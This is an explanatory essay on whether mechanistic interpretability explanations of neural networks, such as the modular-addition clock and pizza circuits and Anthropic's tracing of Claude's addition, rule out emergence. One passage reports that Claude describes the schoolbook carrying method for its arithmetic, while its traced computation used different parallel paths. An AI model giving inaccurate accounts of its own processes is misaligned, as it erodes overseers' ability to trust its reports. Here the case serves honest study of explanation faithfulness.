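# Does Explaining a Neural Network's Behaviour Show That It Is Not Emergent?

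## The question and the terms it needs

In philosophy and the sciences, a property of a whole is called emergent if it depends on the whole's parts and yet is in some way new or independent of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado, which depends on its dust and debris and on the smaller things that make them up, but which a person can understand rather well without knowing any particle physics. In the 2020s, researchers began to apply the word widely to artificial neural networks, the programs behind large language models (LLMs), because these networks acquire abilities that no programmer wrote into them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who reverse-engineer trained networks, have since found out how some of these abilities work. If researchers can explain a behaviour from a network's internals, does that show that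 the behaviour was never emergent, or that it is no longer emergent?

The language model Claude can add 36 and 59 correctly without writing out any steps, although the company Anthropic trained it on text and gave it no procedure for arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's researchers traced the computation and found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, the other determines its last digit, and together they yield 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical account, which concerns a lightweight version of the model. Two people may agree about all of these facts, yet one may say that the ability was not emergent and the other that we now know how it emerged.

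Versions of both reactions have appeared in print. In 2023 researchers at Stanford argued that some apparently sudden gains in language models look gradual under a different measure. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the science committee of the US House of Representatives then declared the best-known paper on emergent abilities debunked. That dispute was about measurement, not circuits, but the committee reasoned in the same way, concluding that the phenomenon was not emergent because someone had accounted for it. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes the other side. Responding to researchers who hoped to demystify emergence with a mechanistic explanation, he calls this "not a satisfactory goal".

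### How a network runs and how it comes about

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its input numbers by another number, called a weight, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2 and the neuron's output is 0. If the second weight were 1, the sum and the output would both be 4. The output is called the neuron's activation. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed once the network is trained.

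Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its inputs. Havlík points out that without the function inside each neuron, any number of layers could merge into one, and the network could not handle complicated problems. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output.

Training sets the network's weights, which begin as random numbers. A training algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired outputs more likely, and repeats this many times. Programmers write this algorithm but not the method the network eventually uses to solve its task, which is why CSET describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

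The test case throughout this report is a network much smaller than Claude. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to add numbers modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 20 makes 120, which is 7 past a full turn, so the answer is 7. The researchers trained the network for 40,000 rounds on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. They then worked out from its weights and activations that it adds by turning each number into a rotation about a circle and combining the rotations.

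The question of how the finished network gets from 100 and 20 to 7 is about a forward pass, and it is separate from the question of how training gave the network weights that do this. Nanda and colleagues answered both, but they needed separate work for each. Most research in the field has concentrated on what trained networks have learned, with less on how and why the mechanisms form, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). The verb "emerge" covers both questions, so someone who has found only a circuit and says "now we know how it emerged" may be claiming too much. The two paths in Claude explain how the sum arises from the parts on each occasion, but not how training produced those paths. Most philosophical definitions of emergence concern the relation between parts and whole.

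### Levels, base, dependence and reduction

A level is a degree of detail at which one can describe a system, with its own kinds of parts and regularities. The modular-addition network can be described at a low level as multiplying and adding numbers, at a high level as doing clock arithmetic, and in between as a set of circuits. The middle levels can be hard to find because the obvious units (neurons, parameters, attention heads) often don't correspond neatly to functional roles, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes.

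The base of a property consists of the lower-level parts, properties and relations from which the property supposedly emerges. Whether the property looks new can depend on what we include in the base. For example, a property of a neural network may look new if the base includes only the individual neurons, but much less new if it also includes all their connections.

Philosophers usually explain a property's dependence on its base in terms of supervenience. Properties of one kind supervene on properties of another if things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same shape, weight and arrangement of colours as the original, so these properties supervene on the painting's microphysical properties.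 Its price can differ, so price does not supervene on them. Similarly, two networks with identical weights and connections cannot differ in whether they add modulo 113 (leaving aside rounding errors in the hardware). Networks with different weights can still share this ability. Nanda and colleagues trained networks from five random starting points, and all of them learned the task. Both sides of the dispute can accept all of this, because almost every theory of emergence requires emergent properties to depend on their base.

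Reduction is a stronger claim than supervenience. If one thing reduces to another, it is nothing over and above that other thing or, put differently, the other thing fully explains it. In the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel's classic model, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's, together with bridge principles that connect the two vocabularies. For the network, a bridge principle might be that its "answer" is whichever number gets the highest score at the output. Philosophers generally agree that reduction requires supervenience. Whether supervenience is enough for reduction depends on what else reduction requires, such as identity between the properties or a derivation that somebody could know.

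### The removal argument

The thought behind "so it was not emergent" is a short argument:

1. This behaviour has a full explanation from the network's weights and circuits.
2. Whatever has such an explanation is not emergent.
3. So this behaviour is not emergent.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "emergent" has the same meaning throughout. The truth of premise 1 depends on how complete the explanation is, and the truth of premise 2 depends on what "emergent" means.

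Premise 1 is doubtful for Claude's addition. Anthropic concedes that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it captures may be an artefact of the tools. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also stresses that a mechanistic explanation always concerns a particular behaviour over a particular range of examples, so an account of how a model adds two-digit numbers may not apply to how it solves word problems.

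There is also no agreed point at which an explanation counts as full. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), on explainable AI, sets a strict standard under which a full explanation must include every causally relevant part and operation. Accounts of neural networks leave out the physical hardware, so by that standard they are "mechanism sketches", though they are often good enough for their purpose. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask how findings about neurons, features and circuits support a mechanistic explanation in the first place, and propose five principles for drawing such inferences.

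The modular-addition network is the test case because it is about the most favourable one available for premise 1. Nanda and colleagues claim to have fully reverse-engineered its algorithm, and a formula built from that algorithm accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. If the removal argument fails even here, the problem is probably premise 2. The researchers present their work as a way of understanding emergence and do not draw the removal argument's conclusion.

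Havlík denies both premises without separating them. Against premise 2, he holds that emergence is a natural process with nothing mystical about it, so an explanation has no mystery to remove. He also rejects premise 1, holding that nobody can deduce what a whole network will do from a description of each neuron's activity, even in principle. That claim is plausible for a large language model at present. It is much harder to maintain for a network whose algorithm researchers have worked out from its weights, unless "each neuron's activity" excludes the way the neurons connect.

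### Deducing, predicting, explaining, reducing and explaining away

The word "explained" in the removal argument can mean several things, and writers often treat them as one. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) describes the basic question of reduction as whether the properties or concepts of one science "can be deduced from or explained by" those of another, although one is possible without the other.

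To deduce something is to derive it from other truths. You can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high. Even so, one influential account treats explanation as a kind of deduction. On this account, a physicist explains the acceleration of a falling body by deducing it from Newton's laws and the initial conditions. Neural networks pose a problem for this account. Anyone with the weights and enough patience could calculate a forward pass by hand and deduce that a network trained to add modulo 113 will answer 7 when given 100 and 20, without learning how the network adds. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly points out that one could in principle write down a whole language model as a single gigantic function, but that this description would be useless as an explanation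 of the model's behaviour.

Predicting a behaviour requires less than explaining it. A commuter who has noticed that the Monday train runs late can predict that it will be late next Monday without knowing why. Likewise, anyone who has seen the modular-addition network answer thousands of pairs correctly can predict that it will get the next one right. People can also explain events that they failed to predict, as when a plumber shows why a pipe burst unexpectedly.

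A mechanistic explanation of a behaviour shows how parts and their arrangement produce it. For example, bread dough rises because yeast gives off gas and the stretchy dough traps it. This explanation identifies the parts and what each does, and makes clear why both are necessary. The account of the network in terms of rotations is also a mechanistic explanation.

Something that has been reduced to something else still exists. A bath is still hot even though its heat is the energy of moving molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes most reductive views as conservative in this sense. On these views, if thoughts reduce to brain states, and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too.

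To explain something away is to show that it never existed. For example, a family hears footsteps in the attic, then discovers that the noise is coming from a cooling pipe and nobody is walking there. The history of science has more important cases, including demonic possession, which gave way to mental illness, and phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies released. A network's apparent abilities can also be explained away. Anthropic considered the possibility that Claude had simply memorised an enormous addition table. If it had, the tracing would have explained away its apparent ability to calculate. The researchers instead found a way of calculating, so they did not explain the ability away.

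A defender of the removal argument can grant this and reply that the adding remains after the explanation but its emergence does not. If "emergent" works like "unsolved", the adding really was emergent until someone explained it, just as a crime really is unsolved until someone solves it. If it works like "haunted", the explanation shows that the adding was never emergent, just as finding the noisy pipe shows that the house was never haunted. And if "emergent" names some feature of how the parts produce the whole, an explanation might leave that feature unchanged, or even reveal it.

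### What "emergent" can mean

Premise 2 therefore needs a separate test for each of the main meanings in use:

- Strong emergence: a higher-level property depends on its base but has something fundamentally new, usually a causal power that the base lacks.
- Explanatory emergence, a notion of the philosopher Elanor Taylor: a property is emergent if and only if no explanation is available of why parts so combined always have it.
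- Subset weak emergence, which Jessica Wilson defends: a higher-level property depends on its base and has some, but not all, of the base's causal powers.
- Simulation-based weak emergence, from Mark Bedau: a large-scale state follows from the small-scale rules, but one can derive it only by simulating them.
- Emergence as dependence on organisation: a property of the whole depends on how the parts are arranged, as mass does not.
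- Emergence as a simpler description, the sense that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, recommend: a system comes to allow a compressed, higher-level description that still predicts what it will do.
- Emergence as sudden or unpredicted ability, which goes back to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*: larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

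## What a mechanistic explanation of a network contains

Premise 1 of the removal argument is that a behaviour has a full explanation in terms of the network's weights and circuits. To judge this premise, we need to know what such an explanation must contain and how researchers can check that they have one.

### Parts, activities and organisation

Philosophers of science developed their account of mechanisms largely with biology and neuroscience in mind, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* applies it to neural networks. On this account, a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. For example, yeast and stretchy dough work together to make bread rise.

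Anyone who knows a mechanism also knows what would happen if a part changed. For example, bread dough without yeast would produce no gas and stay flat. Many philosophers define causes in terms of such interventions, so that X directly causes Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Neural networks suit this approach unusually well because researchers can set any activation to any value, run the network again and repeat the experiment exactly. An ablation disables a part of the network, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average.

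Interventions are necessary because a network may contain information that it never uses. Researchers can train a separate program, called a probe, to read some property of the input off the network's activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* compares this to throwing block letters into a pond and recovering the word from the ripples. Good enough equipment might succeed, even though the pond does not use the word.

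Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic in this field:

- Model-level: it concerns the network itself and not the product around it, such as a chatbot that can also search the web.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions that merely help with prediction.
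- Causal-mechanistic: it follows a continuous chain of causes from input to output, with no unexplained gaps.
- Falsifiable: some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

None of these conditions requires an account of the transistors. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple activity, or explain it in terms of channels in the cell's membrane. Both levels are mechanistic, and where to stop depends on what the researcher wants to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise accept that one can interpret a network only at some chosen degree of precision.

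Explanations can differ in other ways too. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* sorts them by level of organisation, mode of analysis, the period they cover and how widely they generalise. "Full" in premise 1 can therefore only mean full for a particular behaviour, at a particular level and precision.

### Why "it only multiplies matrices" is not an explanation

A mechanistic explanation of a network identifies the parts responsible for a particular behaviour and what each part does. The common statements that a language model merely predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) or merely multiplies matrices (grids of numbers such as its weights) are true, but they redescribe the model's activity without identifying those parts. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls it the re-description fallacy to settle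 disputes about a model's abilities with such statements.

The modular-addition network answers no better than chance before training and almost always correctly afterwards. It multiplies matrices of the same sizes in both cases, so the matrix multiplication cannot explain why only the trained network can add.

Treating "It gives the right answer because it has learned to add" as an explanation is the same mistake at the other end of the scale, because the sentence only names the behaviour.

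The removal argument needs an explanation of a specific behaviour, such as the account of the modular-addition network. Some people reject emergence in neural networks on the ground that the networks are all just matrix multiplication, but this does not support premise 1, because it does not explain any behaviour.

### How the modular-addition network adds

Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition helped found this kind of research, and the task has since become a standard test problem. Their network receives two numbers and an equals sign. It turns each number into a list of 128 values, called its embedding. Four attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the input to another) bring information about both numbers to the equals sign. A layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and a final set of weights turns the neurons' activations into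 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

The embedding places each number a on several circles, with cos(wa) and sin(wa) giving its position on each. Here w = 2πk/113, where the frequency k is a whole number that determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. With k = 1, the step from one number to the next would be 1/113 of a full turn, as on a clock with 113 hours. With k = 14, it is 14/113. The trained network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

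Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. The attention heads and neurons have to combine the two points in accordance with a pair of rules from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A full turn brings a point back to where it started, so the network needs no separate step for subtracting 113.

The last set of weights compares the combined point with every candidate answer c, using a third rule:

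cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input, so the network can store them as fixed weights. It computes this cosine for each of the five frequencies and adds the results to get the score for c.

If a = 100 and b = 50, their sum is 150, which is 37 more than 113, so the correct answer is 37. On the circle with k = 14, the number 100 lies 1,400/113 of a turn from the start. Subtracting 12 full turns leaves 44/113 of a turn, or about 140°. By the same calculation, 50 lies at 22/113 of a turn, or about 70°. The two angles add up to 66/113 of a turn (about 210°), which is the position of 37 on this circle.

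The number 100 has coordinates (−0.768, 0.640), and 50 has coordinates (0.341, 0.940). The two addition rules combine these into (−0.864, −0.504). The candidate 37 has the same coordinates, so the third rule gives 0.864² + 0.504² = 1, the highest value a cosine can have.

The same thing happens on the other circles. When c = 37, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines peak together. This happens for no other candidate. The table gives the values for the correct answer and three wrong ones, assuming all five frequencies count equally.

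| Frequency k | c = 37 (correct) | c = 38 | c = 45 | c = 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The table also shows why the network needs several circles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a single circle is imprecise because the neighbours of the correct answer score almost as high as the answer itself. On the circle with k = 14, the numbers 37 and 45 are neighbours and their scores differ by less than 0.002. On the circle with k = 35 they lie almost opposite each other, so that circle clearly separates them. The highest totals after 37's are those of 21 and 53, and each is only about half as large. In the real network some frequencies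 have more weight than others, so the actual scores are somewhat different.

### How to test such an explanation

An explanation can predict the right outputs and still describe the wrong mechanism. Anthropic reports that when Claude is asked how it added 36 and 59, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method does give 95, but Anthropic's researchers found that Claude used the two parallel paths instead.

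In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the schoolbook account has behavioural faithfulness because it gives the same outputs as the model, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer.

An explanation should also be complete, meaning that it includes everything the network uses for the behaviour. Researchers can test this by disabling every part of the network that the explanation covers. If the network can still do the task, it must be using something the explanation omits.

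Nanda and colleagues ran both kinds of test. They first examined the weights with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 frequencies the embedding could have contained, only six had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of their size left over.

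The researchers then checked whether the neurons' activations contain the signals that these weights are supposed to use. According to the explanation, each of the ten patterns should pick out a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) from the activations. Each did, with between 93% and 98% of the variance explained. Most individual neurons also specialised in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, waves of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity.

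All of this could still be a pattern that the network contains but does not use, so the interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers removed each of the five frequencies from the scores in turn, and each time the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose significantly. When they instead removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the parts left out of the explanation were slightly harmful, perhaps because they were left over from earlier in training. They also replaced the activations of the 433 specialised neurons with values from simple formulas, and the network's accuracy did not change.

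The most direct test of the explanation's completeness was to erase the ten patterns from the neurons' output and leave everything else. The loss rose to 5.27. A network that assigned equal probability to all 113 answers would have a loss of about 4.73, so what remained did worse than random guessing and could not do the addition.

These are strong results, but they cover the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons more than what happens in between.

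### Clocks, pizzas and the missing middle step

The trigonometric rules require the network to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). An ordinary neuron cannot multiply two inputs, because it only applies ReLU to a weighted sum. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Nanda and colleagues had described the neurons' inputs and outputs without explaining how the layer computes the outputs from the inputs. The 2023 explanation was therefore unfinished by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's condition that there be no gaps.

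By then researchers also knew of more than one way to do the task with circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the algorithm that adds angles the "clock" and attributed the multiplication it requires to the attention heads. In some of their networks, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always received equal weight. These networks could not use attention to multiply, yet they still learned the task.

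Zhong and colleagues called the alternative algorithm the "pizza". The network takes the average of the two points, which is the midpoint of the straight line between them and usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the pizza the midpoint falls in. The score for c on each circle becomes

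|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the same as in the clock. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers lie. On the circle with k = 14, 100 and 50 are 70° apart, so a pizza network would multiply all its scores from that circle by about 0.82. This reduces the circle's influence on the total but doesn't change how it ranks the candidates. If two numbers lie directly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, so the factor is zero and the ranking depends entirely on the other circles.

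The researchers used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They isolated one circle at a time in a network with fixed attention and compared its scores with each formula. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of its answers right with a single circle and 91.4% with three, as one would expect if each circle handles some inputs that the others cannot.

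Both kinds of network add correctly, so nobody could have discovered the difference between them by checking answers alone. Faithfulness is also a demanding standard for an explanation, since the clock formula's 75% might have seemed adequate if nobody had thought of a better formula.

Yip and colleagues then supplied the missing step for pizza networks. Each neuron receives the same wave shifted by a different amount, cuts off the negative part and passes on the rest with a weight that follows a wave of its own. The shifts are spread almost evenly around the circle, so each neuron in effect contributes a thin rectangle to the area under a curve. The rectangles add up to approximate an integral whose exact value is ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), the cosine needed for the scores. Together, many neurons that can only add and cut off negative values compute what none of them could alone. The finding held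 in another 150 networks, and the researchers used it to prove limits on the layer's errors without running every input.

Later work supports this picture for simpler two-layer networks without attention. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the weights follow suitable waves, the chance that the network gives the correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Each neuron's average contribution is a fixed positive multiple of the required cosine, so with enough neurons the correct answer stands out from the noise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that trained networks still work perfectly when researchers replace ReLU with any of a broad class of other functions. The mechanism therefore seems to depend on a feature these functions share rather than on the exact shape of ReLU.

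Two studies from 2025 question whether the clock and the pizza are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, regard them as versions of a single, more abstract procedure that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in the network gives a less precise clue of the same kind. In the earlier example of the circles, the one with k = 14 narrows the answer down to a group that includes 29, 37 and 45, and the others eliminate the wrong answers. The researchers also found that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with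 the logarithm of the modulus.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks. They found that networks with ordinary attention and networks with fixed attention feed nearly identical patterns into their neurons. Both produce the disc of midpoints that had been thought to be the mark of the pizza circuit. They also found this disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock circuit. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

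The new comparison does not show that Nanda and colleagues were wrong about their own network. It used addition modulo 59 and did not re-examine the original network. It also counts a network as a clock only if the angles are added before the neurons are involved, whereas Nanda and colleagues held that the attention heads and neurons jointly add them. Their account of how the angles are added may need correction, but the circles, the five frequencies, the form of the scores and the ablation results do not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

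Premise 1 is true of the modular-addition network if a full explanation only has to identify the main steps and show by intervention that the network depends on them. If it must also explain what each neuron does, the premise was false in 2023 but is now true of close relatives of the network and probably true of the network itself. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the method to another task, modular multiplication.

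### Large language models

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do and testing the descriptions. The parts of the modular-addition network were relatively easy to find because most neurons specialise in one frequency. In a large language model, a single neuron or attention head typically responds to several unrelated things, so researchers first have to look for a better way to divide the network.

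Anthropic's 2025 account of how Claude adds relies on attribution graphs. To make them, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for the model's layers of neurons. The replacement uses a much larger number of features instead of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many are easy to interpret. For a given prompt, the researchers trace which features strengthen or weaken which others and draw the result as a graph. They then intervene on the original model to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

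The graph for 36 + 59 shows the features on each of the two paths. On the path for the last digit, one feature becomes active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. The features on the other path respond to the approximate size of the two numbers. This account has parts, activities and organisation, and the interventions provide some evidence that it is faithful.

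This account is much less complete than that of the modular-addition network. The replacement does not reproduce the original layers exactly, so the researchers add error terms that make up the difference on each prompt. These terms contain whatever the features did not capture, and nobody knows what they do. Where an important influence passes through one, the chain of causes has a gap. The graphs also take as given which tokens the attention heads attend to, without explaining why. Each graph covers a single prompt, so researchers need many graphs to support a general claim about addition. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

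Completeness is also harder to test in large models. When researchers disable one layer of a language model, later layers sometimes compensate for much of the loss. So if disabling a part does little damage, the part may be unimportant, or the model may have a substitute for it.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding that Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open-weight language model, uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for several kinds of problem, including months, weekdays and hours of the day. If a question about months leads to the sum 14, later layers convert it to February. The small network does modular addition directly on circles, while Llama first does ordinary addition and then, in this example, subtracts 12. So even a good explanation of how one network adds may not apply to another. The paper also cautions that phrases such as "the addition circuit"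 are convenient simplifications.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. They think the gap may widen as models grow. The open problems they list include incompleteness and difficulty scaling up. They propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims because the field's standards are still changing. They also warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence. Anyone who uses premise 1 to deny that an ability of a large language model is emergent runs this risk.

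## Emergence as what the parts do not explain

Premise 2 of the removal argument is that whatever has a full explanation in terms of its parts is not emergent. Some views make this true, or nearly true, by definition, because they define an emergent property as one that knowledge of the parts does not yield. Defenders of these views disagree about whether a deduction or an explanation is missing, and about whether it must be missing permanently or only for now. The answers determine whether a network's behaviour, once explained, was never emergent or has stopped being emergent.

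### Broad's criterion

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, a group now known as the British Emergentists asked whether physics could explain life, mind and chemical bonding (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad stated their position most precisely in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925). Some biologists of his day thought that living bodies contain a special ingredient, and others thought that they are complicated machines. Broad pointed out a third possibility, that a living body might contain nothing but ordinary chemicals and still follow laws that nobody could work out by studying those chemicals elsewhere.

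Broad's criterion concerns wholes made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R. All such wholes share some characteristic property, and the parts can also occur in other arrangements. The property is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how A, B and C behave in isolation or in other wholes. Broad's emergentist therefore agrees with the mechanist that the parts and their arrangement completely determine the property, and disagrees only about whether it can be deduced.

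A deduction can fail because it needs two independent kinds of information: how each part behaves separately, and the law by which those behaviours combine. Broad gives the example of two taps. If one delivers ten litres a minute and the other five, it does not follow logically that together they deliver fifteen. They may share a pipe, so each runs more slowly when both are on, or one may run hot and the other cold, so the volume changes when the water mixes. We expect fifteen because we have found a general law by watching other things combine.

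Where such a law exists, people can predict the behaviour of a whole they have never seen. Someone who knows about springs and wheels, and learns how a clock is put together, can work out what it will do without having seen one. Broad thought silver chloride was probably different because, as far as anyone knew, no general law led from the properties of silver and chlorine to those of their compound. Chemists therefore had to study samples of silver chloride itself.

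The words "even in theory" mean that a property is not emergent merely because it is difficult to predict. Broad imagined "a mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If the properties of silver chloride are emergent, even the archangel could not predict them without observing a sample.

### What happened to the chemical examples

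Broad admitted that he had no conclusive example, and he qualified his claims about chemistry with "so far as we know". In 1927 the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind into a molecule. Their equation came from earlier work on single atoms and applies to atoms both apart and together, so it was the kind of general law that Broad had found missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that emergentism lost popularity soon after he wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry weakened the boundaries between the sciences. Broad's archangel, who can do any calculation, would not need the approximations that chemists still use for all but the simplest molecules.

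If the archangel can deduce a compound's properties from quantum mechanics, it could also have done so in 1925, when no human could. The discovery of quantum mechanics therefore showed that chemical properties had never been emergent in Broad's sense, rather than ending their emergence. Whether a property is emergent in this sense does not depend on what people can explain at the time.

Deducing a property from the parts refutes the claim that it is emergent, but failing to deduce it does not prove the claim. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and self-declared reductionist, accepts in his online notebook on emergent properties that reductionism would be false if some property did not follow even from the parts' properties and relations taken together. But he does not see how anybody could establish that such a property exists, because the most we can ever report is that we have not managed the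 deduction so far. Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt likewise observe in *Explaining Emergence* that scientific progress has often falsified claims that something is unexplainable in principle, though they add that the concept of emergence keeps coming back.

### Broad's test applied to the network

The modular-addition network is like Broad's clock in that its behaviour can be deduced from its parts and their arrangement. The same is true of a pair of neurons that together compute the distance between two numbers, x and y, which neither does alone. One neuron gives x and y the weights 1 and −1, the other gives them −1 and 1, and a later step adds the two outputs. Given 3 and 5, the weighted sums are −2 and 2. ReLU replaces negative sums with 0, so the total is 2. Given 9 and 4, the total is 5. Anyone who knows the weights and the rule for ReLU can deduce that the pair computes distance without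 having seen such a pair at work.

The modular-addition network has roughly 200,000 weights instead of four, and attention heads as well as neurons, but its behaviour can be deduced in the same way. The law of composition is that the output of one part becomes the input of the next, and programmers use the same law in networks that do tasks other than addition. The network's answers follow from its weights and the rules of arithmetic, so its input-output behaviour was never emergent in Broad's sense, and would not have been even if nobody had found a circuit.

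One might question whether the trained wiring counts as known. Broad only allows knowledge of the parts "in isolation or in other wholes", but these weights exist only in this network. Training adjusted them to one another, and nobody could learn them by studying other networks.

Broad worded his criterion twice. In the fuller version the archangel also knows the parts' "proportions and arrangements in this whole", so the criterion allows knowledge of how the parts are arranged. The clock example requires the same reading, since the person who predicts the clock's behaviour must first learn how it is constructed. A clockmaker may cut a wheel for one particular clock, but this does not make the clock's behaviour emergent. The only knowledge Broad rules out is what comes from observing how wholes of this kind behave. One can read the weights from a file without running the network, so knowing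 them does not break his rule. If we excluded knowledge of the wiring, the network's ability would count as emergent, but so would the behaviour of every clock.

*Emergence's Collapse Problem* offers a looser version of the criterion, which counts a property as strongly emergent if deducing it would require so much information that the deduction is physically impossible. Broad dismissed limits on calculation as trivial. Both versions give the same result for a neural network, because a computer completes the deduction every time it runs the network.

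Premise 2 is therefore true in Broad's sense, but the conclusion does not depend on the circuit. The same reasoning applies to a large language model that nobody understands, since its next-token scores also follow from its weights. So Broad's criterion cannot distinguish a network that researchers have explained from one they have not.

### Emergence relative to a theory

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that it makes no sense to ask whether something is emergent without specifying what counts as a part and which attributes of the parts count as known. The choice of parts matters because, for example, the volume of a wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules. The known attributes must also be specified, because if we can list "forms a transparent liquid with oxygen" among the properties of hydrogen, the transparency of water follows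 at once.

Finally, one must say which theory is available. When a wire connects pieces of copper and zinc standing in sulphuric acid, a current flows. Someone who knows the laws of batteries can predict this, but without those laws no amount of knowledge about copper, zinc and acid is enough. Even deriving the weight of a water molecule from the weights of its atoms requires a law that weights add up, which relativity has shown is not strictly correct.

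Hempel and Oppenheim therefore define emergence relative to a theory T, a part relation Pt and a class of attributes G. A characteristic is emergent if we cannot use T to deduce it from a description of the parts that covers every attribute in G. They conclude that emergence reflects the extent of our knowledge rather than a trait of the phenomena, so a characteristic that is emergent today "may lose its emergent status tomorrow".

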